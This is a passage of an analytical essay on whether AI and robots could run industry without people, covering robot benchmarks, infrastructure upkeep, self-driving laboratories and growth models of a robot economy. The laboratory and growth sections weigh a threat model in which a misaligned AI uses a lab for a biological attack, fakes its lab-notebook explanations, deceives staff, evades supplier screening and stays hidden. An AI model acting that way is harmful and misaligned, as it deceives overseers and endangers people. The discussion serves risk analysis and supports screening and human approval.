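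An AI could replace the expertise of the suppliers' specialists sooner than their manual work. When ASML's specialists could not travel during the pandemic, they used augmented-reality headsets to guide engineers at customers' plants. This resembles the AI-directed labour that Cotra and Lee discussed, except that human experts gave the instructions.

Data centres have come closest of the five links to running without human visits. In 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed cylinder containing 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, where nobody could repair them, and brought it up two years later. The servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. Microsoft thinks the nitrogen inside and the absence of people knocking into things both helped. But AI servers use far more power and give off more heat than these did, and the cylinder got its electricity by cable from the shore.

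Most substations and many hydroelectric dams and wind farms have no staff on site. The United States employs fewer than 50,000 people to operate power stations and direct the flow of electricity, less than half the number who put up and repair the lines. An AI could do much of the operators' work with software, but not the physical work of line workers, such as climbing poles.

### Factories with the lights off

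Some companies already say their factories run without people. The best-known example is FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots. Since 2001 its robots have built other robots in buildings that can run unsupervised for up to 30 days before people have to come back. In 2003 a company vice-president said that FANUC turned off the heating and air conditioning there. The factory still depends on bearings, chips and raw materials for motors from elsewhere.

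At a Philips plant in the Dutch town of Drachten, 128 robot arms assembled electric razors when *The New York Times* visited in 2012. Several dozen people worked each shift, about a tenth as many as at a comparable plant in China. Xiaomi opened a phone factory near Beijing in 2024 that can make more than 10 million phones a year. The company says it has fully automated the key processes there. The screens, batteries and processors come from other factories.

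All three make huge numbers of nearly identical products, so it is worth engineering every movement in advance. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* makes the same point about industrial robots generally, citing an arm that welds the same car-frame joint thousands of times. A count of who is in the building at night leaves out the people who planned the movements, installed the arms and adjusted them until they worked.

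In 2018 Elon Musk admitted that Tesla had made a mistake by automating production of its Model 3 car too much. The company removed a complicated network of conveyor belts. It also abandoned a robot meant to lay fluffy fibreglass mats on battery packs, because people were much better at picking up the mats.

### What robots can do now

If an AI could control robots as well as a person can, it could do the adjusting itself, and companies have started testing humanoids on jobs that vary from one moment to the next. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced results for Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It controlled Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robots had to sort loose metal brackets from a bin into the right containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,”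 Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) notes that the project is still a proof of concept.

The 96 per cent success rate is hard to interpret because the companies did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the production line was moving (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A robot that handled 1,000 brackets a day at that rate would get about 40 wrong. A worker nearby could correct them, but in a factory without people the mistakes would accumulate. Tasks with more steps would also fail more often. If a repair took 50 steps, each with a 96 per cent chance of success, and the robot could not correct its errors, it would complete the repair only 13 per cent of the time.

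DeepMind's other results were uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model succeeded every time at serving pastries with tongs and 93 per cent of the time at closing a toolbox lid, but only 52 per cent of the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and 40 per cent at folding trousers. In an earlier comparison, reported in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the July 2026 version of the model succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts at screwing one in. A maintenance robot with the same pattern would remove parts much more reliably than it fitted replacements.

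General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and could keep whatever notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

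Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But across all the models, 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack, and no attempt at loading a washing machine got a single piece of laundry inside.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers 12 sets of tests, nearly all simulated, and eight kinds of real robot setup. When GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, could take ten times the usual number of steps in simulation, its success rate on a test called RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9 per cent, because it noticed failed actions and tried again. Nothing wears out in a simulator and a mistake only wastes time, but on real robots the model could not simply keep trying, since a failed attempt might damage something or run past a deadline.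 It also had trouble telling whether it had finished a task, finding out why it had failed and recovering from mistakes it could not undo, each of which is a large part of a repair technician's job.

A simpler experiment shows that the trouble starts with precise placement. In 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot arm and put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Dropping a block into a bowl allows an error of several centimetres, whereas fitting a bearing into its housing allows almost none.

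These results may soon be out of date. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, calculates that the odds of the leading system outscoring a fixed 2024 model doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. On one test with real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. If the recent pace lasted another year, Playground expects the best model would complete nine in ten, at about 3 minutes and $12 each, though three months is a short period to extrapolate from. At the slower two-year pace, it expects about a quarter, which is still more than double the current rate.

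Videos are weaker evidence than any of these tests, because a company can film until something works. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots project, tried to avoid this problem in 2025 by choosing the tasks himself. His "Humanoid Olympic Games" included opening a self-closing door, turning a sock the right way out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. He thought robots at the time could do none of them. Within a few months, the start-up Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of his tasks with ordinary cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. Holson has since set a harder list that no robot has completed.

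He had published the tasks in advance, so the company could not pick only those its robot already did well. But it could still train the robot for those tasks, whereas an AI looking after a power station would have to deal with unexpected faults. No robot in these tests had to work for months and do its own repairs in a plant where other machines were also failing.

### Are the bodies already good enough?

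Binder argues that these failures come mostly from poor control. A person in a booth can drive a crane, land a drone or operate a surgical robot, so these jobs don't depend on the person's body. If an AI could do everything a remote worker does, it should be able to learn the same controls. The large models that make plans are too slow to adjust a grip many times a second, but a smaller, faster program can do that.

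On this view, a demonstration is good evidence of what the robot's body can do even if a person is controlling it, secretly or openly. Binder cites a *Wall Street Journal* test of NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, in which an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset used it to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. Artificial Analysis's models almost never got a dish into the rack. NEO and the G1 have different hands, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a better controller would help a great deal.

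Binder's case is strongest for factories. Industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than people, and some can lift 2,300 kilograms. Companies use them mainly for repetitive jobs because setting up an arm can cost several times its price, and any variation in the parts can stop it. An AI could do the setup and handle the variation. There is some early evidence that an AI could do the setup. Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to an off-the-shelf robot dog without human help when Anthropic tested it in August 2025. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 was completing the tasks about 20 times faster than the quickest team of Anthropic employees had, but adds that language models are far from having solved robotics.

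Engineers can also bolt a screwdriver to a factory robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need fingers to hold it. Existing machines can detect from the twisting force when a screw has gone in crooked. Binder makes a similar argument about building sites, where most of the hand work is coarse and machines supply the force. A remote-controlled demolition machine with interchangeable tools could dig and lay pipes, and robot arms could replace the basket on a lift. Binder admits to having only sketched these machines, without going through the tasks one by one.

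Repairs are harder, but part of the difficulty is diagnosing the fault, which an AI could do by thinking. The robot then has to reach the fault and push hard enough to fix it. People can push about three times as hard when braced against something as when standing free, so Binder suggests that a light robot could clamp itself to the machine or to a heavy weight on wheels.

Binder grants three exceptions. One is the routing of cables, which have no fixed shape and move unpredictably. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires, but people still assemble almost all the wiring bundles in cars. When Russia's invasion stopped production at plants in western Ukraine in 2022, Volkswagen and BMW had to halt some assembly lines for lack of wiring. Robots also contain many cables, so this gap in automation affects the factories that would make more robots.

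Another is work by feel, such as joining a connector behind a flange or undoing a bolt inside a cabinet. Brooks's argument about touch applies fully here, and today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. The last is cramped old equipment designed for a person to squeeze into.

Engineers can design equipment to avoid some of these jobs. Airlines and data centres often remove a whole faulty unit and repair it on a bench, where there is room to work. New plants could have cables within a robot's reach and parts that slide together on guide pins. But Binder assumes that people would do the awkward jobs while the new equipment was being installed. Without people, an AI would have to scrap whatever its robots could not repair.

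The demonstrations are also weaker evidence for Binder's view of heavy work than of housework. NEO folds laundry, but hardly anyone has shown a humanoid digging or using power tools for long. Binder thinks this is because manufacturers have aimed at homes, where safety matters more than strength. That may be right, but a robot that could pull a seized pump out of its housing every day for a year would be much better evidence that humanoids can do heavy work.

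### If the repairs stopped

If every maintenance worker stopped tomorrow, while software ran the control rooms and fuel kept arriving, cooling could fail first, within hours at an unlucky data centre. On 30 August 2023, a dip in the electricity supply knocked out the chillers at a Microsoft data centre near Sydney. Several did not restart automatically, and the three people on the night shift could not reach them all before the water became too warm for a normal restart. Microsoft had to shut down servers to protect them, and later raised the night team to seven. Most data centres would not have such an incident in any given week, but some of the world's thousands would, and without maintenance workers they could not be repaired.

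Without people, chip plants would start to lose production within weeks because nobody would clean the etching machines or replace worn parts. Even fully staffed plants recover slowly from interruptions. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut stopped the flash-memory fabs that Toshiba Memory and Western Digital shared in Yokkaichi, Japan, and the companies needed about a month to restore normal production. Processors already in use would keep working if the plants stopped.

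Power lines would become a problem sooner. American electricity customers had an average of about 1.4 interruptions each in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and spent about five and a half hours without power. If those interruptions happened at random and each needed a repair that nobody made, half the customers would be permanently cut off within about six months. Large data centres would probably do better, since they connect to high-voltage lines that fail less often, and operators can clear some faults by switching circuits. But each line lost would put more load on the rest. On 28 April 2025 the grid that serves mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, and engineers took until the next morning to restore it.

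A data centre that loses grid power runs on batteries for a few minutes, then on diesel generators. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Driverless lorries might bring more, but the generators need fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours, so they would not run for long without a mechanic.

Power stations in good condition would last longer than the power lines. American nuclear reactors run for 18 to 24 months before they have to stop to refuel, which takes hundreds of extra workers. GE's maintenance guide for large gas turbines gives 24,000 hours of operation, nearly three years, as the typical interval between inspections of the parts exposed to the hottest gas. A turbine might keep running past that point, but smaller components such as pumps and valves would often fail before it.

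How long the processors last depends on how many of them each failure disables. According to Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, a language model trained on 16,384 graphics processors, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. About half of these faults, roughly 200, were in the processors or their memory, which is equivalent to 8 per cent of the processors a year. If each fault disabled one processor for good, half of them would still work after about eight years. But the processors sit in servers of eight, and if one bad processor made a whole server useless, half the servers would be out of use in about a year. Some faults disappear after a restart, which would lengthen both times, but wear with age would shorten them. AI Impacts' estimate of five to seven years falls between the two.

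An AI could change the order by installing solar panels, spare cooling units and servers sealed like Microsoft's in advance. Otherwise, within days or months, it would first need robots that could restart a chiller, change a generator's oil and reconnect a fallen power line.

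## What automated laboratories can and cannot do

An AI that wanted only to cause harm might need just the use of one laboratory, and could ignore the chillers and power lines.

Most industrial output grows in proportion to the size of the plant, so a car plant twice as large makes about twice as many cars. Some laboratory products, however, can multiply after they leave the laboratory. A new material may start as a few grams and a written method that any number of factories can follow, and an infectious organism copies itself. RAND's researchers could not rule out disease as a route to extinction, and the molecular factories Yudkowsky describes would also start with somebody mixing proteins. A biological or chemical catastrophe might therefore need very little industry. The danger depends more on how much laboratory work an AI could get done without relying on people who understand the work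 and could refuse to do it than on the size of its industrial base.

### From one experiment to the next

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the process as a cycle. The program starts with existing information, such as a prediction of how well each possible mixture will work. It selects the next experiments and translates them into instructions for the instruments. Pumps or robotic pipettes then dispense tiny volumes of liquid into plastic plates, each with dozens or hundreds of wells. Robot arms may carry the plates to an incubator and then to a reader, which measures how much light each well absorbs or gives off. The program uses the readings to correct its predictions, and the cycle starts again.

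The program that chooses which mixture to try next is often statistical. Bayesian optimisation, for example, divides its attempts between mixtures similar to the best so far and mixtures for which it has little data. A language model can now choose instead, or turn a request in ordinary English into commands for the instruments. Mistakes then matter more, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

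A cloud laboratory is one that customers use over the internet. The Scientist's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science* describes customers specifying an experiment and getting the data back while robots handle the samples. If a human customer chooses every experiment, the laboratory is remote but not self-driving. A self-driving laboratory may be available only to researchers on site. An AI with no body would benefit most from a laboratory that was both remote and self-driving.

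### Experiments that AI models have run

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. They chose a standard test protein that glows green, so instruments could measure the yield from its light.

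GPT-5 designed each plate as a list of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Software rejected any design that broke the laboratory's rules, such as one that included an ingredient the laboratory did not stock, and the instruments ran the rest. Over six months they tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

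People did more than the preparing, loading and unloading of materials that Smith and colleagues describe as the main human work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that ran the instruments. When identical mixtures gave very different results in the first round, they tested ingredients by hand and changed several stock solutions. They bought extra chemicals that GPT-5 had requested and paid another company to produce the DNA in bulk. The record price comes from follow-up tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes, not from the automated plates. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that such work still needs experienced operators.

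It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. After the third round, the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. They improved the DNA and the bacterial extract too. Results jumped in the next round, and any of these changes could have been responsible. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, likewise cautions against crediting AI with the whole gain.

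AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves more of the work to AI. Its agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the procedure and write the code for the instruments, tasks that Ginkgo's staff had to do for GPT-5. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that the system stored digital information in DNA and read it back exactly, in a run of 11,382 hardware operations. Even if each operation had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of spoiling the experiment, a run that long would succeed only about one time in three.

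Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still prepared AutoDNA's reagents and restocked its supplies. People also interpreted some of the results and dealt with a few equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals.

In a much simpler experiment, described in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour without human help. It completed six runs of 48 attempts each in a little over 24 hours, or about five minutes per attempt. A language model needed fewer attempts than Bayesian optimisation. But dyes are cheap and stable, and the robot could measure how close each mixture was within minutes.

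Biological experiments can go wrong without any machine reporting a fault. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups and gradual drift among the causes. Only two of the 480 plates in GPT-5's main rounds had serious design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake left only two sugars in every well. The mistake was easy to spot because the plate produced no protein, but an error that cut the yield by a tenth might have been mistaken for a real result.

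Errors of interpretation can be harder to catch. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California announced that their self-driving laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists reviewed the data and argued that it had not discovered any, and the team later corrected the paper. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that even the routine operation of such laboratories takes some human attention.

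### How many there are

Only a handful of companies run commercial cloud laboratories for biology, according to the essay *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, though nobody seems to keep a reliable count. One of them, Emerald Cloud Lab, reportedly charges more than $250,000 a year, and new customers usually need a lot of help setting up their work.

Research laboratories are more numerous. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) mentions a group of seven in Canada, for work ranging from medicinal chemistry to polymers, and a 60,000-square-foot site at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh with more than 80 major instruments. PNNL's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026) describes another at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State. Attwood's *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (2026) reports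 that the University of Nottingham in Britain has built one for materials. Deutscher's *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in September 2026.

Ginkgo's lab, AutoDNA and the A-Lab bring the count to 14, and a thorough search would certainly find more. The dye experiment used a commercial robot, a plate reader and existing software, so an ordinary university department could build something similar. A reasonable guess is that the world has between several dozen and a few hundred self-driving laboratories, mostly in North America, Europe and East Asia, and that very few of them are large. Many more laboratories own some automated equipment. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* says that much of this equipment sits unused because it suits only one or two procedures, though Ginkgo has an interest in saying so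 because it sells a more flexible system.

### Screening customers and orders

A design on a computer cannot poison or infect anyone until somebody makes it. This gives suppliers a chance to stop a dangerous project, whether a person or an AI is behind it. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes synthetic DNA and related molecules as essential to biotechnology but open to deliberate or accidental misuse. Many companies that make DNA to order therefore check whether the customer is a genuine organisation with a legitimate use for the product, and compare the order with genetic sequences that could be dangerous. Specialists can then examine any match.

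A cloud laboratory can check its customers in the same way, but it also has to consider what the whole experiment is for. The software checks in the GPT-5 and AutoDNA projects had a different purpose. AutoDNA first runs its code in a simulation, which protects the equipment and the result. The simulation might show, for example, that the code would take a measurement before putting the sample in the instrument. James Zou, in a commentary that Turner quotes, argues that laboratories should separately screen experiments for misuse before running them. Turner would add limits on access and a record of who authorised each piece of work. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, agrees that the laboratory would need explicit human authorisation and a way to pause experiments in progress.

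The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that cloud laboratories also complicate export controls. Governments use these controls to restrict the sale of sensitive equipment abroad, but a customer abroad can use a machine remotely without importing it.

### Who would notice

Ordinary laboratories also have an informal safeguard, since a technician doing the work by hand may ask what it is for. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, reports that the builders of automated laboratories want to relieve researchers of their most laborious tasks. This may also remove the person most likely to ask. Turner adds that users need less practical expertise because experts have already built it into the system. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objects that once someone starts AutoDNA, they are "not in the loop".

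The way researchers measure autonomy may make this worse. On the scale in *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a system gets a lower rating if a person must approve each routine run, but not necessarily if a person only monitors it and can press an emergency stop. AutoLabs, PNNL's program for turning a researcher's aims into robot instructions, gets a lower rating for this reason. A laboratory that wanted a higher rating would have to stop requiring that approval, which can prevent a bad experiment before it begins. Smith and colleagues say materials cost more than staff in a laboratory like theirs, so the change would probably save little money.

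Approval is useful only if the person giving it understands the experiment. GPT-5 tested about 5,000 mixtures in an average round. It explained its reasoning in a laboratory notebook, but wrote so many entries that the team asked it to rank its own suggestions for new ingredients. A misaligned AI could have written a false explanation, and a person loading bottles might not have known.

Suppliers and slow reactions limited GPT-5 more than supervision did. It proposed enzymes that might have lowered the cost, but the team could not buy most of them and so never tried them. Each reaction usually took 20 hours, however fast the model was. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to only five days of the six-month project, though, so reactions were not the main delay. Better automation could shorten much of the remaining time. It would help less with experiments on growing cells or live animals, which can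 take weeks or months whoever runs them.

An AI that needed a laboratory for a single attack would face these limits, but its suppliers would still be delivering. It would have to deceive a few staff throughout the project and pass any screening by the suppliers. It might not need automation if it could persuade people to do the work, as the AIs Karnofsky describes would. The small number of self-driving laboratories is therefore weaker protection than good screening.

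An AI trying to live without people would get much less from a laboratory. It could use one to look for a better battery or a substitute for a scarce metal, but it would still need factories to make them. It would also need a way to keep the laboratory supplied. GPT-5's project alone used 580 plastic plates and a steady stream of purified chemicals.

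## How fast a robot industry could grow

Keeping even one laboratory supplied indefinitely would take an industrial base. By the middle estimate above, running that base without people would take about 9 million capable robots. Manufacturers have sold roughly 50,000 humanoids since the start of 2025. Growing from 50,000 to 9 million takes seven and a half doublings, which would take 60 years if the number of robots doubled every eight years, or until 2034 if it doubled every year.

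### Ten doublings

The world's stock of five million industrial robots grew by 9 per cent in 2025. At that rate, it would double in about eight years and reach 20 million in sixteen. A stock of 20,000 humanoid robots would have to double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase, to reach 20 million. If it doubled every year, it would get there in ten years and outnumber the industrial robots by then.

Humanoid production has recently grown even faster than that. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that rate, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They think four-legged robots are a better guide. Manufacturers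 made about 81,000 of those in 2025, mainly for inspection and security, and output was doubling every ten months.

These trends are for robots that people build in factories that people run. If robots could do all the work, the limit on growth would be how fast the whole industry behind them, including the mines and power stations, could copy itself.

### An economy that reproduces itself

Binder calculates that limit from the American input-output tables in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The calculation assumes full automation from the start, so it shows what could follow if machines did every job in industry, but it is no evidence that they ever will.

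Let x be a list of what each industry produces in a year. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, all of that output has three uses:

- Industries use up some of it as inputs, such as the steel that goes into a machine. This is Ax, where A records how much of each product every industry needs per dollar of its own output.
- Some replaces equipment and buildings that have worn out. This is Dx.
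- The rest becomes new equipment and buildings. If K is the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, an economy growing at rate g has to add gKx every year.

The three uses have to add up to the total:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

With only one industry, the letters become ordinary numbers and the equation rearranges to

g = (1 − a − d) / k.

Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and wears out 10 cents of equipment, so a = 0.5 and d = 0.1. That leaves 40 cents to invest. If it takes 80 cents of capital to produce a dollar a year (k = 0.8), the 40 cents buys enough new plant to produce another 50 cents a year. The growth rate g is therefore 0.5, and the industry doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.4 years. These figures are invented but not far from Binder's results.

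The equation has to hold for about 400 industries at once. A shortage of steel would delay the machine makers, while a surplus would mean that some steel mills weren't needed. Binder solves for the one mix in which every industry grows at the same rate and nothing runs short. Machinery makes up 17 per cent of output in that mix, compared with 1 per cent in the United States today. Construction rises from 5 to 20 per cent, and robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4 per cent.

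Real economies grow far more slowly because they reinvest much less. Binder points out that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces what has worn out.

### Nine months to two years

Binder's economy also has to produce the robots and computer chips that replace its workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and works almost continuously. If its work would otherwise cost $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks.

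Humanoids cost more than that now, but prices usually fall as production rises. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) starts from about $100,000 per robot and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, as happened with solar panels. Five or six doublings would then reach Binder's figure, and ten would bring the cost down to about $10,000.

Binder also models a case in which robots and computing cost ten times as much. If factories kept their present hours, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years. This case should also cover robots that last six months instead of five years, since their owners would have to buy ten times as many replacements. The frequent breakdowns that worry Lee might therefore slow a robot economy without stopping it, provided the robots could still do the repairs.

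The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run as in a wartime emergency | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and chips cost money | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
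| New equipment takes 1 month to start work, buildings 6 | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots can work through the night but cutting tools still wear out and equipment still has to cool. The economy would then double in 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything, or in 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consumed somewhat under half of what it could otherwise reinvest. If an AI had outlived humanity, there would be no human consumption, so the 9-to-14-month range would apply.

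Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because a half-built factory produces nothing while everything around it multiplies. If a plant takes L years to build, the industry will be e^(gL) times larger by the time it opens, and builders have to start work on a correspondingly larger plant. In the one-industry example, the growth rate becomes

g = (1 − a − d) / (k × e^(gL)).

A six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 1.4 to 1.7 years. Six months is optimistic for an average factory. Most take one to two years to build, though Binder counts only about half of that time as delay because builders do not need all the materials on the first day. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days.

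The result is not specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries and set aside Britain and Ireland, whose figures looked unreliable. The others had doubling times between 1.0 years (France and Finland) and 1.8 years (Germany).

All of this assumes the production methods of 2017, which made sense when labour was expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for methods better suited to robots. Factories could do without offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. They could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. They could even return to older techniques. A steel mill of 1947 employed more people than a modern one but used less machinery per ton of steel, which is worthwhile if robots are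 cheap. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The calculation assumes that a modern economy could adopt old methods product by product, and Binder is less confident in it than in the original one.

### A shorter route to a similar answer

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use US manufacturing figures to estimate how quickly a robot industry could double in size. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value had gone into more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management could shorten that time, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate roughly a year or less.

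Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how quickly a humanoid robot could earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would be worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the manufacturer can spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. An industry doubling every few months would have to build most of its factories from scratch and recover the cost almost immediately. Allowing for this raises the estimate back up to one or two years, and removing the cost of human office work lowers it to about one. They give this second method less weight.

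The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their first method, and Arnscheidt also did early work for Binder's series. Both calculations essentially divide factories' output by their cost, so they would share any error in that approach. Davidson and Hadshar are also less definite in their appendix than in their headline figure. The appendix ends by putting the first doublings "on the order of a few years", and they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

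Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to increase with experience. They estimate from cost data for other industries that the cost of making a robot would halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, and that each halving would double the growth rate. If the cost halved after every three doublings and the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about five and a half years, instead of ten at a constant pace. The estimate covers only robots, and they accept that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly and limit the whole industry's growth.

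### Getting there from today's economy

Binder's annual doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has many restaurants and relatively few machine-tool factories, so its mix would have to change before it could grow that fast.

An invented economy with two industries, steel and machines, shows how the change works. Making one unit of steel a year requires one machine and uses up 0.2 units of steel. Making one machine a year requires half a machine and uses up 0.5 units of steel. If nothing wears out, the economy grows fastest when it makes 1.6 machines for each unit of steel, doubling about every nine months.

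Suppose, though, that the industry starts out making ten units of steel a year and only one machine. If every new machine goes into making more machines, machine production doubles every four months, but steel production doesn't grow until the machine makers catch up, about 17 months later. Steel production then doubles twice, taking nine months each time.

Binder finds the same pattern in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which models the transition with 71 American industries and keeps consumption at its present level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Utilities, which are mostly electricity, grow slowest of the important industries because they are already large and power stations require a lot of capital.

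| Output of utilities | Today's hours | Plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The table leaves out construction delays. With those delays and a realistic level of saving, Binder expects the first doubling to take four to five years, even with plants running day and night, and the second to take about half as long. If Americans saved only 30 per cent of their income, roughly what they save now, and everything took a year to build, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

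At first, the number of robots grows much faster than utilities do. In Binder's round-the-clock scenario, it passes 20 million around the fourth year. If it started at 20,000, it would have doubled ten times by then, in less than five months each time, while utilities doubled only about twice. Robots can multiply this fast because the existing economy makes the first ones, and 20 million of them need only a small share of its metal and electricity. Later, they can multiply only about as fast as the mines and power stations do.

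Binder also works out what would happen if investors built a separate automated sector and left the old economy alone. If they put a fraction s of national income Y into it every year, and it reinvests all its own output, its capital after t years is

K = sY × (e^(gt) − 1) / g.

If the new sector receives 13 per cent of national income, about what Americans now invest in physical capital, it matches the old economy in roughly five years. With 0.1 per cent, it takes twelve years. This 130-fold cut in investment adds only seven years because most of the growth comes from the sector's own output.

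In the United States, 0.1 per cent of national income is about $30 billion a year, which a large company can afford. But in the formula, even the first dollar of capital works as a complete miniature economy. A real robot economy would have some unknown minimum size, below which it would have to keep buying chips and bearings from outside. A misaligned AI that hoped to start small and stay hidden would therefore probably depend on outside suppliers in its early years.

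### Machine tools and gears

The new factories would need machine tools, and so would the factories that made those tools. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first and cheap only later. His transition model includes this shortage, which is one reason the first doubling takes so long.

If humanoid robots suddenly became useful, Denain and Rivière find that the tightest limit on production would be the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, and if every suitable one in the world went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Hands with many motors could triple the number of reducers per robot. But reducers need far less precision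 than chips, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding production.

Denain and Rivière also studied how industries responded to past emergencies. American fighter production grew by a quarter each year before the country mobilised for the Second World War, and then nearly tripled each year. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing, even with government money. New factories now take six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West, though American car makers have converted existing plants in under a year.

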